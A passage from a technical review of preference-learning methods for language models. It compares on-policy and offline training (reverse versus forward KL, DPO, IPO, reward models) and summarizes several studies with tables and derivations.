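E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, so maximizing the left side means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). Offline imitation methods such as best-of-N instead minimize a forward KL to the reweighted data.

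DPO fits this scheme less well, because Tajwar and colleagues do not show that it minimizes a reverse KL. They prove that for any preferred response, there is some rejected response for which a negative gradient widens the gap between the two at least as fast as imitation alone. A real dataset may not contain that rejected response.

Textbook accounts of the two divergences usually concern models that are too simple to match the target. Lemma 6.4 in the paper shows that the route also differs when the model can match it exactly. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and training takes one gradient step with learning rate η. The log-probability of a response then changes by

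Forward: η(q − p) + constant

Reverse: η · p · (log(q/p) + KL(p ‖ q)) + constant.

The paper gives no numerical example of the effect of the factor p in front of the reverse step. The table below applies the lemma to two responses that are equally likely now but have target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and shows how far one step moves their log-probabilities apart.

| Current probability of each response | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
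|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92η | 0.45η |
| 0.01 | 0.023η | 0.45η |

The reverse step is twice as effective for the common responses but about twenty times weaker for the rare ones, and the two steps are equal at a current probability of about 0.195. The paper's theorem on the speed of reverse KL accounts for this by requiring a minimum current probability. The study's main empirical finding is that on-policy sampling helps most when good responses are rare, but the speed advantage disappears for very rare ones.

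*Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) derives the same property for training small draft models, which guess a larger model's next tokens. Reverse KL gives unlikely tokens almost no gradient, which the paper counts as a strength because the draft model does not waste capacity on tokens it will hardly ever propose. This property may also help a language model keep what it knows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reverse KL can shift one group of responses without disturbing others.

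Some direct evidence supports reverse KL in preference training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties that keep each update close to the policy that generated the samples. The forward penalty gave steadier training but lower final performance. The comparison changed only the penalty, so it does not test whether the explanation holds for the whole objective.

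The lemma also simplifies both kinds of training. Its forward step uses the exact target, while an imitation method learns only from the responses in its dataset. It also treats each response separately, although a language model builds responses from tokens that may each be fairly common. Gradual progress may explain the experiments better. Each batch moves the policy towards somewhat better responses, and from there it can sample better ones still. This would fit the bandit problem, which rewards every good token, and the length tasks, where a slightly shorter response is slightly better.

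Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they give no rigorous statistical guarantees and did not study reward model quality. The second limitation matters more in practice, because a reward model can learn length much more easily than human preference.

### Models that learned more from other models' responses

If a model must already sample good responses to improve, a weak model may gain little from training on its own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They gave each of five models two rounds of DPO. In each round, the preference pairs came either from UltraFeedback (off-policy) or from the model itself at the start of the round (on-policy). PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labeled all the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

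| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, then off | Off, then on | On, then off | On, then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

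Llama-3, which had already been through RLHF, always gained more from its own responses. The other three models always scored higher with off-policy data, but many of these differences are under a point on a test of 805 prompts and could be noise. Zephyr is stronger evidence because it did best with UltraFeedback first and its own responses second, and two rounds on its own responses left it 14 points behind that order.

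Sun and colleagues propose that training has an early stage, when varied data help most, and a later stage, when quality matters more. To test this, they trained Zephyr on response pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were higher in quality than UltraFeedback's and less varied, meaning that models gave the two responses in a pair similar probabilities. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After a first round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's pairs, 3.0 from another round of UltraFeedback, and 12.5 from its own responses. Variety and quality therefore explain part of the pattern, but Zephyr still gained most from its own responses in the second round.

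They also suggest a way to choose between the dataset and on-policy data that takes little compute. The preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the dataset, and training switches to on-policy data once the policy wins more than half the time. This test picked the better data for Llama-3 and Phi-2 throughout. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons but UltraFeedback was still the better choice.

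These results are compatible with what Tajwar et al. found, even though good responses are rarest for weak models, because the alternatives to on-policy sampling were different. UltraFeedback contains answers from GPT-4 and other strong models that Phi-2 would almost never write, while the better of Phi-2's own two samples per prompt may still be poor. In the length tasks, however, the policy could reach the goal in small steps.

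### A proof that sampling can improve its own data

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, proved a theorem that formalizes the idea of gradual progress. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO depends on the coverage of the reference policy, which is fixed. In on-policy learning, coverage changes because each round samples from a new policy. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so its samples are more informative and the next update is more accurate.

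The analysis covers on-policy DPO in rounds, with a new batch of pairs in each round. C measures coverage and is larger when the starting policy's samples give less information about the best policy. R bounds the distance between the starting and best policies' parameters, and ε is the allowed final error. In the worst case, offline training needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy training needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

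For example, if C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy training about 3,900, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

The proof requires strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy must be a linear softmax, which adjusts the reference policy's probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features, and the best policy must also have this form. The features must vary enough under the best policy for the comparisons to determine every weight. The proof also limits how coverage may worsen with distance from the best policy, though Kim and colleagues show that a crude bound always satisfies this condition.

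Each batch must also contain at least on the order of C comparisons. On-policy sampling therefore still needs more data when the starting model is poor, but this added need does not recur at every level of precision. This is consistent with the results for Phi-2, although nobody has measured C for such models. Well-chosen off-policy data can also help. Kim and colleagues prove that if half of each batch comes from a specially designed fixed distribution, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons required no longer depends on C. Constructing that distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

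In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. The advantage did not appear until the second round, as one would expect if it comes from better samples.

The theorem also assumes that every new pair gets a label drawn from the true preferences, so on-policy training receives new information in each round. In Tajwar et al.'s length experiments, the labels came from a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, these labels add no information about the true preferences beyond what those comparisons contain, so better coverage alone cannot explain why sampling helps there.

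## Tang et al. and the dispute over sampling and the reward model

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind also studied online training in which every label came from a model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. They trained policies online and offline with the same loss, found that online training did better, and tested five possible explanations. None accounted for the whole gap, and they concluded that sampling from the current policy matters in itself. Later studies attribute more of the gap to the reward model, but neither view easily explains all the experiments.

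### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues borrowed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used four public datasets of paired responses: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies, harmless replies, and answers from Chat Arena, where users compare chatbots. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels, then used it as the gold model to relabel the pairs.

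In offline training, a policy of 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabeled pairs. In online training, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then labeled new pairs that the policy sampled as it trained. The offline policies had more accurate labels because theirs came from the gold model itself.

Both methods used the IPO loss, but the paper gives two versions of it. Let h be the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The main text gives the loss as (h − β/2)² and describes a larger β as stronger regularization. This is inconsistent, because a larger β would raise the target for h and push the policy further from the SFT policy. The appendix gives the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which equals β²(h − 1/(2β))². The target is then 1/(2β), which fits the description of β and the usual definition of IPO. At the default setting,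 β = 0.1, the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. With the main text's formula, the target would be an increase of only 5% in the odds.

### The gap at equal KL divergence

Tang and colleagues used the gold model to measure each policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model itself. They plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT policy, treating the divergence as a budget. Win rates rose and then fell in both online and offline training, as over-optimization would predict. At a given KL divergence, online policies generally won more often.

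Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing algorithms by KL divergence matters less here because online training also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, regardless of the KL divergence at which the peak occurred. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpful replies than for the other two tasks. Unequal tuning is also unlikely to explain online training's advantage, because the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, whereas the online runs used one fixed configuration.

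The comparison did not equalize computing power, and online training needs more of it to sample responses and train the preference model. The evaluation prompts also came from the training data, so the results do not show how well either method generalizes to new prompts. The paper presents most results as curves without tables, which makes the exact size of the gap hard to state.

### The same data in a different order

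One possible explanation is coverage, since an online run trains on responses from many versions of the policy, while an offline dataset is fixed. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs and trained new policies on them, again with several settings.

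On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chat Arena, it came close to online performance. The ordered and shuffled runs used the same prompts, responses, labels and loss, so coverage alone cannot explain the difference between them. In the original order, each pair came from the policy being trained on it. After shuffling, the policy could receive pairs generated by a much earlier or later version of itself.

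Performance held steady when the order was lightly shuffled and dropped only under heavy shuffling. This agrees with the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that semi-online training performs about as well as fully online training.

### Better responses and better classifiers

Offline training might also do worse because the responses in its dataset are poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from a policy that had finished online training, and had the gold model label them. Policies trained offline on these pairs were only slightly better than the SFT policy.

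In theory, offline IPO should produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. In this experiment, it produced a far worse one. The theory assumes that the policy that generated the data gives every response some probability and that training reaches the optimum. A softmax policy formally meets the first condition, but a finite dataset from a highly trained policy contains few of the responses that an SFT policy would write, so a model trained on it learns little about which of those responses to avoid.

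Another hypothesis was that preference models are better than offline policies at telling good responses from bad. A policy trained with IPO can also act as a classifier, by favoring whichever response has gained more log-probability relative to the SFT policy. The preference models were 70% to 90% accurate on their training data, compared with about 70% at best for offline policies. But among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Online policies scored slightly below 50% on the original pairs, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies did.

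All the policies, including the online ones, were also no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own responses. If human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an optimal policy would rank every pair correctly. Tang and colleagues infer that none of their policies was close to optimal. This is direct evidence that exact optimization, which the equivalence theorems assume, did not hold.

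The probability of the preferred responses in the original dataset fell in every run, and it fell most in offline training. Online training keeps updating the policy on responses that the policy is currently likely to generate.

The accuracy test shows only that a policy's own skill at classification does not predict how well it writes. Later work examined whether more accurate labels from a separate model help, which this test did not address.

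### Other losses and larger policies

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between online and offline training came from contrasting good and bad responses. They replaced IPO with a best-of-2 loss, which only imitates the preferred response. Online training still did better except on Chat Arena, where offline training was as good or slightly better. The contrastive loss is therefore not the only cause of the gap.

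But the best-of-2 loss also reversed the result of the shuffling test. Policies trained on shuffled data performed about as well as online ones, at least over the range of KL divergence they reached, so coverage could explain most of the gap with this loss. One possible reason, which Tang and colleagues did not test, is that an imitation loss has no negative gradient. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy would no longer write may move probability somewhere unhelpful, while imitating a good response is useful even when it is out of date.

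Tang et al. also trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters but kept the preference model at its original size. On two of the three tasks they compared, larger policies trained on shuffled data came much closer to online performance. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. The larger models used smaller batches and fewer steps, so size was not the only change. Still, the trend suggests that data order may matter less for larger models, but 11 billion parameters is too small to show whether the effect eventually disappears.

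### Offline data close to the starting policy

A final set of experiments varied which policies generated the offline pairs. "Step 800" is an online policy partway through training, and "step 4,000" is the same policy at the end. The gold model labeled all the pairs.

| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the starting policy? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both, approximately | Among the best |
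| SFT policy and step 800 | One | Among the best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Worse |
| Step 4,000 for both | Neither | Worse |

The original dataset counts as close to the SFT policy because that policy had trained on both responses in every pair. Pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 contained better responses that clearly differed in quality, but they were less useful than pairs that included a response from the SFT policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that pairs with an SFT response at least allow a solid first improvement, as the early steps of online training do.

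Their offline baseline was therefore stronger than much ordinary offline training, which uses public preference data from unrelated models. This makes the remaining gap between online and offline training harder to dismiss. Collecting comparisons of the starting policy's own responses may also be an easy way to improve offline training.

### Why a reward model might be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues, who proved the equivalence theorems, object that this account lacks a mechanism, since sampling is in principle unnecessary. They see no clear reason why the same number of online samples should make training easier for the same optimizer.

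They propose instead that judging a response is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token with every possible continuation in mind. With an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the score that the best policy gives to token a after the text s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over all complete responses y that begin with s followed by a. The reward r may be a simple function even when Q is not. A network might then need fewer comparisons to learn r, although it could represent either. Online training would fit a simple reward first and look only for a policy that is optimal for it, while offline training has to search among all policies.

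Their experiments trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with DPO as the optimizer for both methods. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons. For online DPO, the starting policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a pair. The summaries were generated in a single batch, so they became stale as the policy changed during training, as they do in one round of semi-online DPO.

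Across three training seeds, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels. A second pass of offline DPO did not produce the same gain.

Two further results support the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The reward models fit the preferences on new pairs better than DPO policies of the same size did, and were better at picking the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy.

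Another of their experiments fits the sampling account better. When the SFT policy wrote all the responses in the offline dataset and GPT-4o labeled them, online DPO from the SFT policy only matched offline DPO. Using a reward model therefore brought no clear advantage when the responses came from the same source. An online round that started from the offline DPO policy and used samples from that newer policy still helped.

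### Removing the difference between judging and writing

If the gap between online and offline training arises because judging a summary is easier than writing one, it should vanish when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which left a policy almost nothing to plan. An online round then improved the offline DPO policy by about one point at most. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge would effectively need to know each reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

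Both results match the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its labels are probably poor. Online training with poor labels should fail regardless of why it usually works.

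Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. They agree that DPO-style models, which judge responses by their log-ratios, often rank responses less accurately than ordinary reward models, but they deny that this is because a DPO-style model must also learn to write responses. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-style model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but could not write a single correct route.

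They attribute the weakness of DPO-style reward models to their sensitivity to wording. Raising the log-probability of one response can lower that of a paraphrase, because the two compete for probability at each token. An ordinary reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the text, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. In one test, both kinds of model learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the DPO-style models fell to about 2%. On new subjects such as code, however, the DPO-style models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

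These findings weaken the claim that the difficulty of writing responses makes DPO policies worse at judging them, but a separate reward model still has an advantage. The findings are also consistent with Tang et al.'s result that a policy can classify responses well without writing good ones.

Shi and colleagues argue that which method does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited. They add that online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy are equally limited.

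### Better labels without new samples

If the reward model is what matters, its judgments should help even without new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with Pythia-2.8B on single-turn dialogues. They fitted a reward model to the offline comparisons and used it to estimate how likely each preference was. Their method trains the policy on the original responses, using labels that mix these probabilities with the usual all-or-nothing labels. They compared this method with ordinary DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO. The table gives average win rates against the SFT policy and the dataset's preferred responses, including runs in which they flipped some labels at random.

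| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Offline DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Using the reward model's probabilities closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although the paper calls the two methods comparable. This step added no new responses, so sampling cannot account for that half. One likely reason is that the reward model filters out noise. In a separate test, DPO memorized random labels almost perfectly, while a reward model built on the same network did not.

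Fresh samples also mattered. When a DPO-style model replaced the separate reward model in labeling data for iterative training, the final win rate was 66.8%, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Using the separate reward model added another 5.9 points. But with 45% of labels flipped, the reward model was so unreliable that iterative DPO ended far below offline DPO.

Zhang and colleagues call the separate model a key factor in the success of iterative methods, and their results support this. But it does not explain the result of the shuffling test, because the shuffled pairs already had labels from a separate preference model and, under IPO, still fell short of online training on three of the four datasets. The ordered and shuffled data contained the same information and the optimizer was the same, so the timing of samples changed the result in this test. This counters Swamy and colleagues' doubt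 that online samples could make training easier, though it does not identify the mechanism.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the labels differed. Tang and colleagues used their preference model only to pick a winner in each pair, while Zhang and colleagues gained from labels that also included a model's degree of confidence. Neither team trained on shuffled online data with probabilities as labels. That experiment would show how much of the advantage of fresh samples remains when the labels are as informative as the reward model can make them.
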